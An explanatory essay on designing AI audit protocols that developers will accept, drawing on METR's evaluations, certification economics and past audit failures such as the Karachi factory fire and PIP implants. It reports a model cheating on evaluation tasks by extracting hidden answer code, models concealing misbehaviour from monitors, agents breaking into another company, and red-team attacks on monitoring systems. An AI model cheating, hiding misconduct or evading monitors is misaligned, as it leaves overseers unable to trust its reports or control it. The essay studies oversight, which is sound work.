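# Designing AI audit protocols that are rigorous and that developers will adopt

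## What an AI audit is and why it needs the developer's consent

In an AI audit, an outside body (the auditor) checks the claims, systems or practices of a company that builds AI (the developer) against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. Many groups that do this work call themselves evaluators or assessors instead of auditors. An audit protocol is the set of rules the two sides agree on beforehand: what the auditor will check, what it may see and publish, which methods it will use, who pays and how the two sides will settle disputes.

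A good protocol needs both rigour and buy-in. Rigour is how likely the audit is to find a serious fault, if one exists, and report it truthfully. Buy-in is the developer's willingness to sign the protocol, cooperate under it and renew it. More access, more time and more freedom to publish generally raise rigour, but each also burdens the developer, so a drafter who demands too much may get no audit.

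*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) divides the work of an audit into verification and evaluation. Verification means checking whether a particular claim is true, such as a developer's statement of how much computing power it used in training. Evaluation means measuring or describing how a model, or the organisation running it, behaves. An auditor will usually do some of each. If a developer claims that it reviews every serious incident within a week, for example, the auditor can verify that from the records, but still has to evaluate whether the reviews are any good.

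### Testing a model and auditing a company

In June 2026 METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to METR (2026), OpenAI gave the nonprofit the finished model and a "railfree" version, let it read the raw chain of thought (the text a model writes while working through a problem) and answered a questionnaire. METR then gave the model software tasks to estimate its time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time.

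The model cheated so often that METR did not consider any of its time horizon estimates robust. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the general trend, and judged from those that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

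Even with cleaner numbers, METR would have faced a harder question about how to interpret a drop in detected misbehavior. OpenAI had told METR about incidents in which the model misbehaved and concealed it, and METR took some comfort in OpenAI having caught them. If the next model shows fewer such incidents, it may be better behaved or it may be better at avoiding the monitors. METR wrote that a test before release cannot determine which, because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

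METR's work that autumn at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was a company audit. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any speed-up was due to AI. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Anthropic supplied internal data over about 11 weeks and let METR interview employees. METR concluded that the pace had roughly doubled. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the estimate as 1.9 times the rate before October 2025, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also compared Anthropic's public August risk report with a private version and other internal data, and judged that the public report understated the acceleration, a finding it could not have reached by testing Claude.

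A model test covers one system at one moment, while a company audit covers the organisation that builds, guards and uses many systems. Brundage and colleagues warn against treating the part as the whole, which they call an abstraction error. A thief can steal a model that passed every test, a safety team can sign off early because a launch date is close, and a model the company never releases can still do damage inside the company.

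Company audits often include model tests, though. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, along with non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR tested the models as part of assessing whether AI agents inside these companies could start running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. It designed the assessment to be repeated periodically, whether or not a company was about to release a model.

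### What outsiders cannot see

Anyone can test a model that is already public. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen model evaluations between March 2023 and September 2026. Three of them, all of models from the Chinese families DeepSeek and Qwen, had no company involvement. The other twelve were partnerships with the developer, and someone auditing a company can't get most of what they need without such a partnership.

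Unreleased models are the clearest case. The speed-up at Anthropic came from models it had built over the previous six months and kept for internal use, so outsiders could not test them. Developers also keep most of their training records private. When Stanford researchers asked for the five largest public datasets behind OpenAI's model, Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* recorded the answer as "not disclosed" and scored it zero. Training records matter for safety. For example, training against a model's chain of thought can push the model to hide its intentions. METR credited OpenAI with not doing this, but someone who sees only the model's answers has no good way to check.

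Developers also hold the logs of incidents involving their AI. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, another AI company. California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI and, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, alleges that this was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". An outsider learns of such an incident only if a victim notices it, the developer admits it or somebody forces its disclosure.

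Employees also know things that nobody has written down. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, argues in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that auditors discover their own blind spots by interviewing staff. This seems right to me. In other industries the point would be too obvious to need much defence, and it is hard to see what public document could replace these interviews.

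Brundage and colleagues think developers could and should publish more, but that publication will never be enough. Some details are dangerous to publish, such as how a developer expects someone to misuse a model to build a biological weapon, or exactly how the model's safeguards work. Others mean little without an expert to interpret them. They also expect publication to fall further short as developers keep more dangerous systems for internal use or for selected customers.

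No law lets an auditor proceed without the developer's consent. The European Union's AI Act recommends that large developers use outside evaluators but doesn't require it, and the accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that the companies "have all the bargaining power". A developer can also withdraw its consent. METR let any participant in its early 2026 exercise leave silently at any point before that participant approved the use of its non-public information. METR also admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected how hard it pushed back on redactions.

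### What the developer risks and what it may gain

Developers worry about trade secrets. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the 2026 negotiations who said that Anthropic and OpenAI feared evaluators would carry proprietary information to rivals. The same information can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk. Anthropic heavily redacted METR's report on the pace of Anthropic's research. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could give others a roadmap for going faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Both of his reasons are plausible, but an outsider cannot tell how much of the redacted text each one explains.

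Security is a separate worry, because even an honest auditor can be careless or be targeted by attackers. METR (2026) sorts the information it holds into six levels of confidentiality and uses codenames for the most sensitive work. Even so, METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its infrastructure. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

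An audit also takes up the time of staff who answer the auditor's questions and, if it comes before a release, time in the launch schedule. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed to a five-business-day examination of OpenAI's Astra model with the company but got four days, according to NPR. Under the voluntary standard SecureBio follows, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

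An audit can embarrass a developer. In the same month that Anthropic planned to list its shares, METR published its finding that the company's public risk report understated the acceleration. An audit can also either increase or reduce a developer's legal risk. A written list of known faults could help someone like California's attorney general, who accuses OpenAI of putting growth ahead of safety. But Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, points out that a publicly traded developer that fails to employ auditors could face shareholder lawsuits if something later goes wrong. Brundage and colleagues add that a credible audit can serve as evidence of reasonable care. I expect a company's lawyers to favour or oppose an audit largely according to what they think the auditor will find.

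Early warning is the possible gain with the best evidence. Brundage and colleagues cite government testers in Britain and the United States who found safety problems that developers then addressed before release. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at OpenAI in October 2026, with a colleague from the nonprofit Redwood Research, also found new vulnerabilities. A developer would presumably prefer that invited testers find such vulnerabilities before attackers do.

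The commercial gains are more of a forecast. Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI before founding an institute that promotes AI audits, told Kahn that large customers, insurers and investors may come to demand audits. A developer that had passed a rigorous one would then find it easier to win their trust, and so to get contracts and insurance. The prediction is reasonable, but that demand may not appear. Audits could also benefit the whole industry, because a bad accident at one company can set back all the others, as Three Mile Island did in nuclear power. But this gives each developer a better reason to want its competitors audited than to go first, since the first to accept takes on burdens that the others avoid.

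### From short tests to embedded evaluation

OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of early model versions since it launched GPT-4 in March 2023. For the next two years, outside work mostly meant short tests around a release. In October 2025, METR went further and reviewed Anthropic's own assessment of sabotage risk, using internal documents, written answers and staff interviews. The three weeks inside Anthropic's monitoring system and the exercise with four companies followed in the spring of 2026. After the Hugging Face break-in, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both backed embedded evaluation, in which outsiders work inside the developer for weeks or months and use some of its internal systems. By mid-October, six METR employees had Anthropic hardware and office space, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, but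 customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture stayed off limits. OpenAI named four embedded assessors in November, on terms that several researchers thought were much narrower than its chief executive had promised.

### The order of decisions

Suppose a developer claims that its monitoring would catch an AI agent that tried to hide its mistakes, and someone has to write the protocol for checking this claim.

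The drafter first has to define the audit's scope by saying whether the claim covers one model or every agent at work in the company, what would count as a failure, and how much confidence the audit is meant to support (Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for this). The scope determines what access the auditor needs. Here the auditor would need the monitoring logs, permission to attack the system, and time with the engineers who run it. If the developer refuses to share the logs, the drafter should narrow the claim so that the auditor doesn't vouch for something it could not check.

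Once the parties know the scope and the access, they can choose an auditor with the right skills and adequate security, and decide who pays it. The developer has a fair case for withholding some details from publication, since a list of unfixed vulnerabilities would help attackers. But the parties should agree on which details before anybody knows the result, because the developer is likely to consider more of them confidential after a bad finding.

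The schedule depends on all of this. METR found holes in Anthropic's monitoring in three weeks, but developers keep changing their systems, so the drafter has to decide when a change is large enough to require another review. Incentives come last because the drafter needs a finished draft to see what the developer is being asked to give up. The drafter can then work out what would persuade the developer to sign, and to sign again the following year.

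## How a protocol fails by asking too much or too little

The drafter of a protocol can ask for so much that few developers sign it, or so little that auditors find almost nothing at the developers that sign. Which mistake is worse depends on how many developers, and which ones, drop out as the terms get stricter.

### Counting the faults that auditors find

The number of serious faults that come to light under a protocol is roughly a product:

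*faults reported = faults at the developers that sign × share of the risk in scope × chance of detection × chance of honest reporting*

*Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash, 2013) uses a shorter version for voluntary environmental programmes, multiplying the number of participants by the pollution each one cuts. AI audits need the extra terms because auditors can fail in more ways. They can test the released model when the fault is in an internal one, test the right model with too little time or access, or find the fault and have it redacted.

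In an illustrative case, ten developers each have a 20% chance of a serious fault in any given year, so about 100 faults would arise over fifty years of annual audits. If the protocol is strict, two developers sign it and auditors detect 80% of their faults. If it is mild, eight sign and auditors detect 30%. Assuming that either protocol covers all the risk and that auditors report everything they find, the strict protocol reveals about 16 faults and the mild one about 24.

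The mild protocol is narrowly ahead here. With a third member, the strict protocol would tie with it, and with a fourth it would lead by 32 to 24. Scope matters as much as membership. If the strict protocol covers 90% of the risk and the mild one only half, the strict one leads by about 14 to 12. If the mild protocol also let developers strike out three findings in ten, its count would drop to about 8.

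So far every developer carries the same risk. Suppose instead that two of them account for 60 of the 100 faults and the other eight for 5 each. With full scope and honest reporting again, the result depends on what those two do:

| Case | Faults found, strict protocol (2 members) | Faults found, mild protocol (8 members) |
|---|---|---|
| All ten carry equal risk | 16 | 24 |
| The two riskiest refuse both protocols | 8 | 12 |
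| The two riskiest sign only the mild protocol | 8 | 27 |
| The two riskiest sign only the strict protocol | 48 | 12 |

If the riskiest developers refuse everything, both protocols lose half their value and the mild one stays ahead. If they refuse only the strict terms, as one would expect of a company with something to hide, the mild protocol's lead grows. The bottom row is possible because a drafter can offer developers different terms, although a developer that accepts strict terms would normally accept mild ones too. A drafter who spends a year bargaining with the two riskiest developers and signs them finds four times as many faults as one who signs the other eight on mild terms.

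The riskiest developers may not be the ones with the most capable systems. Brundage and colleagues want more scrutiny for the companies with the most capable systems, but they also warn that when only some companies take part in audits, the public stays exposed to the industry's weakest links.

### What a clean report is worth

A fault that auditors missed can be worse than one nobody looked for, because people rely on clean reports. The count above doesn't reflect this difference. False assurance is the confidence that a clean report creates when the audit had little chance of finding the fault.

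Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the confidence that a clean report deserves. Let *p* be the chance of a fault before the audit and *d* the chance that the audit detects a fault if there is one. If the auditors never raise false alarms, then

*chance of a fault after a clean report = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)*

With *p* at 20%, a clean report from the mild audit, which detects 30% of faults, leaves a 15% chance that the fault is there. A clean report from the strict audit, which detects 80%, leaves about a 5% chance. Equivalently, if eight developers each undergo a mild audit every year for fifty years, 80 of the 400 audits involve a fault. Auditors catch 24 of those faults, so 56 of the 376 clean reports are wrong. The strict protocol produces 84 clean reports, and 4 of them are wrong.

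A reader who took both reports at face value would therefore underestimate the risk at the mildly audited developer by a factor of three. A narrow scope makes the error worse. If the mild audit covers only half the risk, its effective chance of detection falls to 15%, and a clean report lowers the reader's estimate of the risk from 20% to between 17% and 18%.

This can reverse the ranking of the two protocols. If developers fix whatever the auditors find and risk is equal across the ten, the mild protocol leaves 76 faults in place, 56 of them behind clean reports. The strict protocol leaves 84, but only 4 are behind clean reports, and the other 80 are at developers nobody has vouched for. If a clean report makes a missed fault more than about 15% more harmful, the strict protocol is better even though it finds fewer faults. A clean report could easily add that much harm, since a hospital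 might adopt a model because of it, or the developer's own safety team might stop looking for faults.

### Why a certifier may reveal little

Some economic research on certifiers paid by sellers supports the case for strictness. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) considers a monopoly certifier that inspects products and chooses what to tell buyers. Lizzeri shows that in a class of such markets, the certifier does best by revealing only whether quality meets a minimum standard, and can still capture a large share of the gains from trade.

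*Informative Certification* (Celik and Strausz, 2026) explains why with a simplified model. If buyers assume that any seller without a certificate has the worst product on the market, every other seller will pay to escape that suspicion, even for a certificate that involves no inspection. The certifier can charge whatever an average product would earn, and buyers learn almost nothing.

Lizzeri's model assumes that sellers know their own quality perfectly, that quality is fixed, and that the certifier wants profit and has no rivals. These assumptions fit AI audits poorly. METR is a nonprofit, and there are several auditors. Lizzeri finds that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. Customers also buy from unaudited developers without assuming the worst. Quality isn't fixed either. *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001) lets sellers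 choose their quality and finds that a certifier then raises it, though not to the level it would reach if buyers were fully informed.

The assumption that sellers know their product's quality fits AI least well, since developers often don't know what is wrong with their own models. Celik and Strausz drop it. In their model, the seller has only a rough idea of the product's quality, and the certifier can also run tests that produce information even the seller lacks. A certifier with no rivals reveals everything the seller already knew but limits testing, sometimes running no informative tests at all. It does this because informative tests are worth most to sellers who expect to pass. If the certifier offers weak sellers a good test at a low price, strong sellers want the same deal, and the certifier has to give up some profit to keep them on the more expensive one. The equivalent in AI would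 be an audit that confirms what is in the developer's own documents and adds no testing. Celik and Strausz still assume a profit-seeking monopolist, so their result applies more to auditors that depend on fees than to nonprofits.

*Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler, 2024) makes the best theoretical case for a milder protocol. In its model, neither buyer nor seller knows the quality at first. A precise test commands a high fee, so only some sellers take it, and those with bad results can pass as sellers who never took it. If a regulator makes the test less precise by combining all results below a cut-off into one grade, every seller may take it and disclose the result. Buyers then learn more in total from the less precise test. Asseyer and Weksler note that Energy Star, a simple label for efficient appliances, covers 96% of the US dishwasher market, while only about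 half of US municipal bonds carry a finely graded credit rating. Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018), in *Coarse Grades*, similarly contrast the voluntary Energy Star label, which shows only that a product passed, with the mandatory EnergyGuide label, which gives the product's exact energy use.

This blurring is a problem for AI safety, though, because it hides differences among the worst performers, and an audit exists largely to tell a mediocre developer from a dangerous one. In Asseyer and Weksler's model, every product also gets sold whatever buyers learn, so information never prevents harm. They acknowledge that this comes from the model's simplicity.

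### Shopping for a friendly auditor

A developer that can choose its auditor can also choose how strict an audit to face. *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) studies the owner of a technology who picks a certifier, knowing that some are more sympathetic than others. The certifier examines the technology, may demand changes, and decides whether to endorse it. Users then decide whether to adopt it. A tough certifier is less likely to endorse the technology, but its endorsement persuades more users.

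Lerner and Tirole find that the owner of an attractive technology goes to a friendlier certifier and concedes less, because the technology needs less help to win users over. *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, by Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, finds this pattern in the policies of real standards bodies, where the friendlier bodies demanded fewer concessions and had better standards. If AI works the same way, the developers with the most popular models have the least reason to accept a tough auditor.

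Lerner and Tirole assume that users know how friendly each certifier is and that users are the ones who gain or lose. But few users could rank AI auditors by toughness, and many of the harms that matter most, such as a stranger using a model to attack a power grid, fall on people who never chose the model. Users can be happy with a system that endangers other people, so pressure from users would produce too little rigour even if they fully understood the audits.

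Their model also leaves out second attempts. *Fear of Rejection?* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2013) includes them and finds that sellers often try a demanding certifier first, then go quietly to an easier one if it turns them down. Certifiers keep rejections secret partly because sellers want them to. In the bond market, an issuer that disliked its proposed rating could pay the agency a "break-up fee", and the rating might never appear. METR's exercise in early 2026 similarly let its four participants leave silently. That probably helped persuade them to join, but it also means an outsider can't tell whether a fifth company joined and left.

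### Voluntary programmes as clubs

Potoski and Prakash treat a voluntary programme as a club. Members pay for something that benefits the public, such as polluting less than the law allows, and in return share a good reputation that non-members can't claim. Stricter rules make that reputation more valuable but deter some companies from joining. More members make it better known, but once nearly every company belongs, membership no longer distinguishes any of them. Because a company could join for the reputation and skip the work, the club also needs outside audits, disclosure or penalties.

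Coglianese and Nash tested the trade-off on programmes run by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). As they report in *Government Clubs* (2008), membership fell sharply as entry got harder, even though the rewards grew:

- To join the 33/50 programme, which ran from 1991 to 1995, a company wrote a short letter promising to cut its releases of at least one toxic chemical by any amount. It got a certificate. More than 1,300 joined.
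- Performance Track asked for a 22-page application, a clean compliance record and a 12-page report every year. Members became a low priority for routine inspections and got some relief from paperwork. It had about 550.
- Project XL offered exemptions from specific regulations, worth millions of dollars to the chipmaker Intel. Applicants had to negotiate with federal and state officials, community groups and environmentalists. It ended with about 50.

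These programmes differed in many other ways that Coglianese and Nash couldn't control for. Their closest comparison is between two awards for school districts that covered the same subject and offered similar benefits. The easier award had 54 members and the harder one 44, so the harder award does more good overall if it achieves at least 23% more per member, which seems a modest requirement. But school districts, unlike AI developers, have no trade secrets, and a gap of ten members is weak evidence.

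Coglianese and Nash also explain why bigger rewards failed to attract enough companies to the stricter programmes. An agency that favours a company looks foolish if the company then causes a disaster, so the agency raises the entry requirements along with the reward. Governments or insurers that reward AI audits may well raise their requirements too.

Club theory assumes that outsiders notice who the members are and reward them. For AI audits, this outside demand is still mostly predicted rather than observed. The theory also suits harms that add up, such as pollution, where a tonne avoided at one plant makes up for a tonne released at another. With AI, nine careful developers can't make up for a catastrophe at the tenth.

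### Signs of each failure

A drafter can't observe the chance of detection directly, and learns who will refuse only after making the offer. But both failures leave traces. Signs that a protocol asks too much include:

- Negotiation costs more than the audit is likely to be worth. Agreements under Project XL took 26 months on average, and companies in the early projects spent about $350,000 per proposal, half of it on dealing with the EPA.
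- Sign-ups run far behind the plan. President Clinton promised 50 Project XL agreements in the first year, and the EPA needed five.
- The only members are ones that would have behaved well anyway, or that have little to lose. By late 2000 about half of Project XL's members were public bodies.
- Companies set up a rival with easier terms, as the American timber industry did when environmental groups launched a strict forestry label.

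The signs that a protocol asks too little are harder to spot, since everybody involved has reason to be pleased:

- Everyone passes, and the result is the same whatever the member did. Up to 40% of companies in 33/50 got certificates for promises that the EPA couldn't quantify, and it never checked whether any of them followed through.
- No failed or abandoned audit ever becomes public.
- The auditors report only what the developer had already told them. METR's work inside Anthropic passes this test, because it turned up vulnerabilities that were new to the company.
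- Disasters happen at places with valid certificates, as they did at a garment factory in Karachi and with French breast implants.

A single protocol can show signs of asking both too much and too little. The paperwork for the EPA's Performance Track discouraged companies, yet agency staff visited only about a tenth of members each year. The EPA's inspector general found that some members did worse than their industry's average on compliance and toxic releases.

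### Terms that raise both rigour and buy-in

Performance Track suggests that the trade-off is partly false. Paperwork can be a burden without helping anyone find faults, and the EPA could have replaced some of it with more visits. ISO 14001, the international standard for how companies manage their environmental effects, also fits the trade-off badly. It requires an outside audit, and Coglianese and Nash judge its demands to be similar to Performance Track's and its rewards smaller, yet it had about ten times as many American members.

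Demand from customers explains part of this, since American carmakers require their main suppliers to adopt ISO 14001. The standard also seems to do some good. Prakash and Potoski found modest improvements on average in how much members pollute and how well they comply with the law. So a protocol with outside audits can have many members if somebody they depend on insists on it. The protocol's terms can help too, and four kinds are worth testing against the model.

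Secure access is the most promising option. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material at the developer's offices, under a strict confidentiality agreement. A developer that worries less about leaks can show more, which raises the chance of detection. If this raised the mild protocol's detection rate from 30% to 50% and kept all eight members, auditors would find 40 faults instead of 24. But it helps only with developers that are sincerely worried about leaks. A developer that fears what the auditors will find can still cite confidentiality, and will raise another objection once secure access is available.

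Limits on changing a protocol could also reassure both developers and the public. Potoski and Prakash note that members fear a club will tighten its standards once leaving has become difficult, while the public fears it will quietly relax them. The International Organization for Standardization, which publishes ISO 14001, addresses both fears by requiring large majorities for any change. A similar rule would probably make developers more willing to sign up to an audit protocol, but its effect on rigour is doubtful. AI changes so quickly that an adequate test may be useless within a year, and a developer could use the voting rule to block a better one.

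Graded audits let each developer choose a level it can manage. Brundage and colleagues argue that a single standard would be too weak where audits need to be strongest and too demanding where a light check would do. The two school awards suggest that a harder grade can keep most of its members. But developers may settle for the lowest grade, and readers may see only the word "audited". Grades raise rigour only if the audit report states the grade wherever it states the result.

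Companies welcome some searches for flaws. They pay penetration testers to break into their systems, and Brundage and colleagues observe that the testers can behave like attackers and still get on well with the client. A developer that wants to fix its monitoring has good reason to want an audit that is likely to detect problems. It has much less reason to want the results published, so this kind of audit can be very good at detecting problems without reporting them honestly. Changing how auditors are chosen and paid can make their reports more honest, as an experiment with factory pollution audits in Gujarat, India, showed, but the law there required the factories to be audited.

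The trade-off is therefore weakest where developers object to waste, leaks or unpredictable rules, all of which a drafter can reduce. It remains where they object to findings that are accurate and damaging. A company won't want to publish that its own risk report was misleading, however well the protocol is drafted. But the drafter can still work out whether a right to publish such findings is worth the members it drives away. If that right doubles the chance that a finding reaches the public, the protocol can lose members that carry up to half of the risk it covers and still do at least as well as it would without the right.

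## Earlier audits that companies accepted and that missed the danger

Companies in older industries have accepted many lenient audits, some of which missed faults that killed or injured people. In Karachi, auditors approved a garment factory three weeks before a fire there killed more than 250 workers. In France, a certifier approved a breast implant maker for years while the company filled its implants with the wrong silicone. The American chemical industry ran a safety programme without outside auditors from 1989 until it began requiring them in 2005, which let researchers measure the auditors' effect.

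### The garment factory in Karachi

Ali Enterprises made jeans for export, mainly for the German retailer KiK. On 20 August 2012 it obtained a certificate under SA8000, a labour standard with requirements in nine areas, including health and safety, child labour and minimum wages. Social Accountability International (SAI), a New York nonprofit, ran the standard, and an agency called SAAS oversaw certification. The Italian company RINA issued the certificate, but a RINA subcontractor did the audit, according to Clean Clothes Campaign, a labour rights group.

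The audit covered a company's policies, procedures and documents, as Zaheer explained in *Italy-based firm under fire for Karachi factory disaster* (2012). It also included a factory visit by two inspectors in August, according to *Inspectors Certified Pakistani Factory as Safe Before Disaster* (Walsh and Greenhouse, 2012).

The factory had good reason to want the certificate because foreign customers relied on such evidence. In a statement carried in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Factory Fire in Karachi*, KiK said that an independent firm had audited the factory four times, "until no fire safety findings were left", most recently in December 2011. KiK also mentioned the SA8000 certificate and said it had placed its orders in good faith.

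The fire broke out on 11 September. Social Accountability International's *Q & A* (2012) put the death toll at nearly 300, while later accounts say more than 250. Whatever started the fire, many workers died because they couldn't get out. Pakistan Today's *Inspectors certified factory as safe before disaster* reports that locked exits trapped them, and the Worker-Driven Social Responsibility Network adds that the building lacked proper fire exits.

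Advance notice may explain some of what the inspectors missed. Aleem Ahmed, who worked at the factory for five years, told Clean Clothes Campaign that fire extinguishers were put up only on days when auditors came. He is only one witness, and he may have been referring to KiK's audits. Still, managers who knew when an audit was coming could also have unlocked the doors for the day.

Advance notice can't explain why the audit missed the lack of exits, since nobody can add exits just for a visit. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Factory certification body fails to assist victims of Karachi factory fire* (2012) reports that the factory was also not legally registered, and advance notice can't explain how it got a certificate anyway. An inspector could have found the missing exits by walking the escape routes, and the missing registration by asking the authorities.

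Each party could also point to someone else's approval. KiK relied on the certificate, SAI on RINA, and RINA on its subcontractor. *Pakistan* (2020), published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, argues that the certificate made things worse because it left neither the owners nor KiK with a reason to improve safety. KiK's statement gives this some support, since the company took the certificate and the earlier audits as proof that the factory had all the fire precautions it needed.

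Little changed afterwards at RINA. SAAS opened an investigation, and SAI's inquiry extended to 17 certified sites in Pakistan, according to 3BL Media (2012). In 2018 survivors and labour groups complained to the Italian office that handles cases under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Faulty Pakistan factory audit* reports that after months of mediation, RINA refused to sign an agreement to pay the families and improve its audits. RINA denied responsibility, and the mediators had no power to make it sign. Binding factory safety reforms came in Bangladesh instead, through the Accord that clothing brands and unions signed in 2013.

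### PIP's breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of silicone breast implants, needed approval from a notified body, a private certifier authorised by a government, to sell its implants in the European Union. The law required the audit but let PIP choose the auditor, much as Enron chose its accountants, Arthur Andersen. PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a German company. The approval opened markets in more than 60 countries, according to EFE.

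The rules required TÜV to check PIP's quality system, meaning its procedures for designing, making and inspecting implants, and from 2004 to examine the design file as well. TÜV approved the quality system in 1997 and renewed that approval three times. It approved the design in 2004 and 2009. The rules allowed TÜV to make surprise visits and run tests during them, but such visits were not routine, as FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit* notes.

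The design file named a medical silicone gel made by Nusil. From October 2002, PIP filled many of its implants with a cheap industrial gel instead. TÜV made 13 inspections between 1997 and January 2010 and never found a breach, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses PIP : la Cour de cassation ordonne un nouveau procès*. The French health regulator found the substitution in a two-day inspection in March 2010. About 30,000 women in France and tens of thousands in other countries had the implants. More than 18,000 of the women in France had them removed. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, went to prison for fraud.

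#### What the purchase records showed

*Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a decision of France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, describes how PIP hid the gel. PIP deleted its purchases of industrial gel from its computer records, and employees hid the gel when they learned that an audit was coming. But nobody altered the records of PIP's purchases from Nusil. Those purchases fell sharply from 2002, and in 2004 PIP made about 20,000 implants without buying any Nusil gel.

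TÜV's auditors checked the purchasing department in November 2004 and again in later audits. Some of them told criminal investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in such an audit. So they had access to both figures, zero for the gel and 20,000 for the implants, but didn't connect them.

TÜV had a serious defence. It argued that its job was to check by sampling that PIP followed the approved procedures for ordering, receiving and storing materials. Matching gel to implants was much harder than it sounds, because PIP bought many materials, including other Nusil products, and also made implants with other fillings. An auditor would have had to separate all of these and allow for old stock and cancelled orders. TÜV said this made sense only if something already looked wrong, and that nothing did. It argued that PIP's implants ruptured about as often as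 other makers' between 2002 and 2007.

Much of this is convincing as a description of normal practice, but less so for 2004, when PIP bought no gel from Nusil. Old stock might have explained the gap, but the auditors could have asked to see it, or asked Nusil how much gel it had delivered. The court noted that a simple question to Nusil would have confirmed that PIP was using something else.

#### What the courts decided

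Courts disagreed for years about whether TÜV had done its job. A commercial court in Toulon held it liable in 2013, an appeal court cleared it in 2015, and the Cour de cassation overturned that decision in 2018. German courts sided with TÜV, according to National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*.

Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in Germany, brought a claim that took the question to the EU's highest court. In *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, which supported TÜV's account of the standard. But the court also held that once there was evidence that a device might break the rules, the notified body had to take every step needed to fulfil its obligations.

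In 2023 the Cour de cassation decided that the purchase records were such evidence and upheld the finding that TÜV had breached its duties of control, care and vigilance. It also found a contradiction in the lower court's award, which covered harm going back to April 2001, before the fraud began. It sent that part of the case to another court. In January 2026 the Toulon court ordered TÜV to pay 371 women between €6,000 and €47,000 each. EFE describes this decision as the first of a series expected.

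Together, the two courts' rulings give auditors an incentive not to look for trouble. An auditor must investigate once it has seen a warning sign, but has no general duty to examine the records where such signs would appear. TÜV lost partly because its auditors had checked the purchasing department, so an auditor that checked less might have been safer in court. An AI audit protocol can avoid this problem by listing the records the auditor must read, instead of relying on a promise to investigate anything suspicious.

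#### The move to surprise visits

The European Commission responded to both weaknesses in its *Commission Recommendation of 24 September 2013 on the audits and assessments* (2013). It asked notified bodies to add unannounced visits to their regular audits and, where a manufacturer might swap raw materials, to compare the quantity of approved material with the number of finished products. At least two auditors were to spend at least a day on site at least once every three years. The manufacturer pays for these visits, according to MedTech Intelligence. The recommendation created no new legal duties, but the Commission asked governments to consider a notified body's readiness to make such visits when deciding whether to authorise that body.

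The French courts found that a surprise visit to PIP would necessarily have exposed the gel. If they were right, a surprise visit every three years would have ended the fraud within about three years, instead of the more than seven it lasted.

In December 2025 the Commission proposed loosening the rules. Morgan Lewis' *European Commission Issues Proposal to Simplify Medical Devices Regulations* (2025) describes a plan for more remote audits, less frequent routine audits, and unannounced visits only "for-cause". Osborne Clarke reports that companies had complained that some routine sampling of documents took effort without any obvious gain in safety. It adds that the Commission would be able to set rules for unannounced visits and sample tests.

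The complaint about sampling may well be fair. Limiting surprise visits to cases with a known reason for suspicion is harder to defend, because TÜV's auditors had such a reason in 2004 and didn't notice it.

### Responsible Care

Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes on their members only in industries the public distrusts. The American chemical industry was one of these. After an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, most Americans blamed chemical companies in general. The share with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the industry's trade association launched its environmental code, Responsible Care, and made it a condition of membership.

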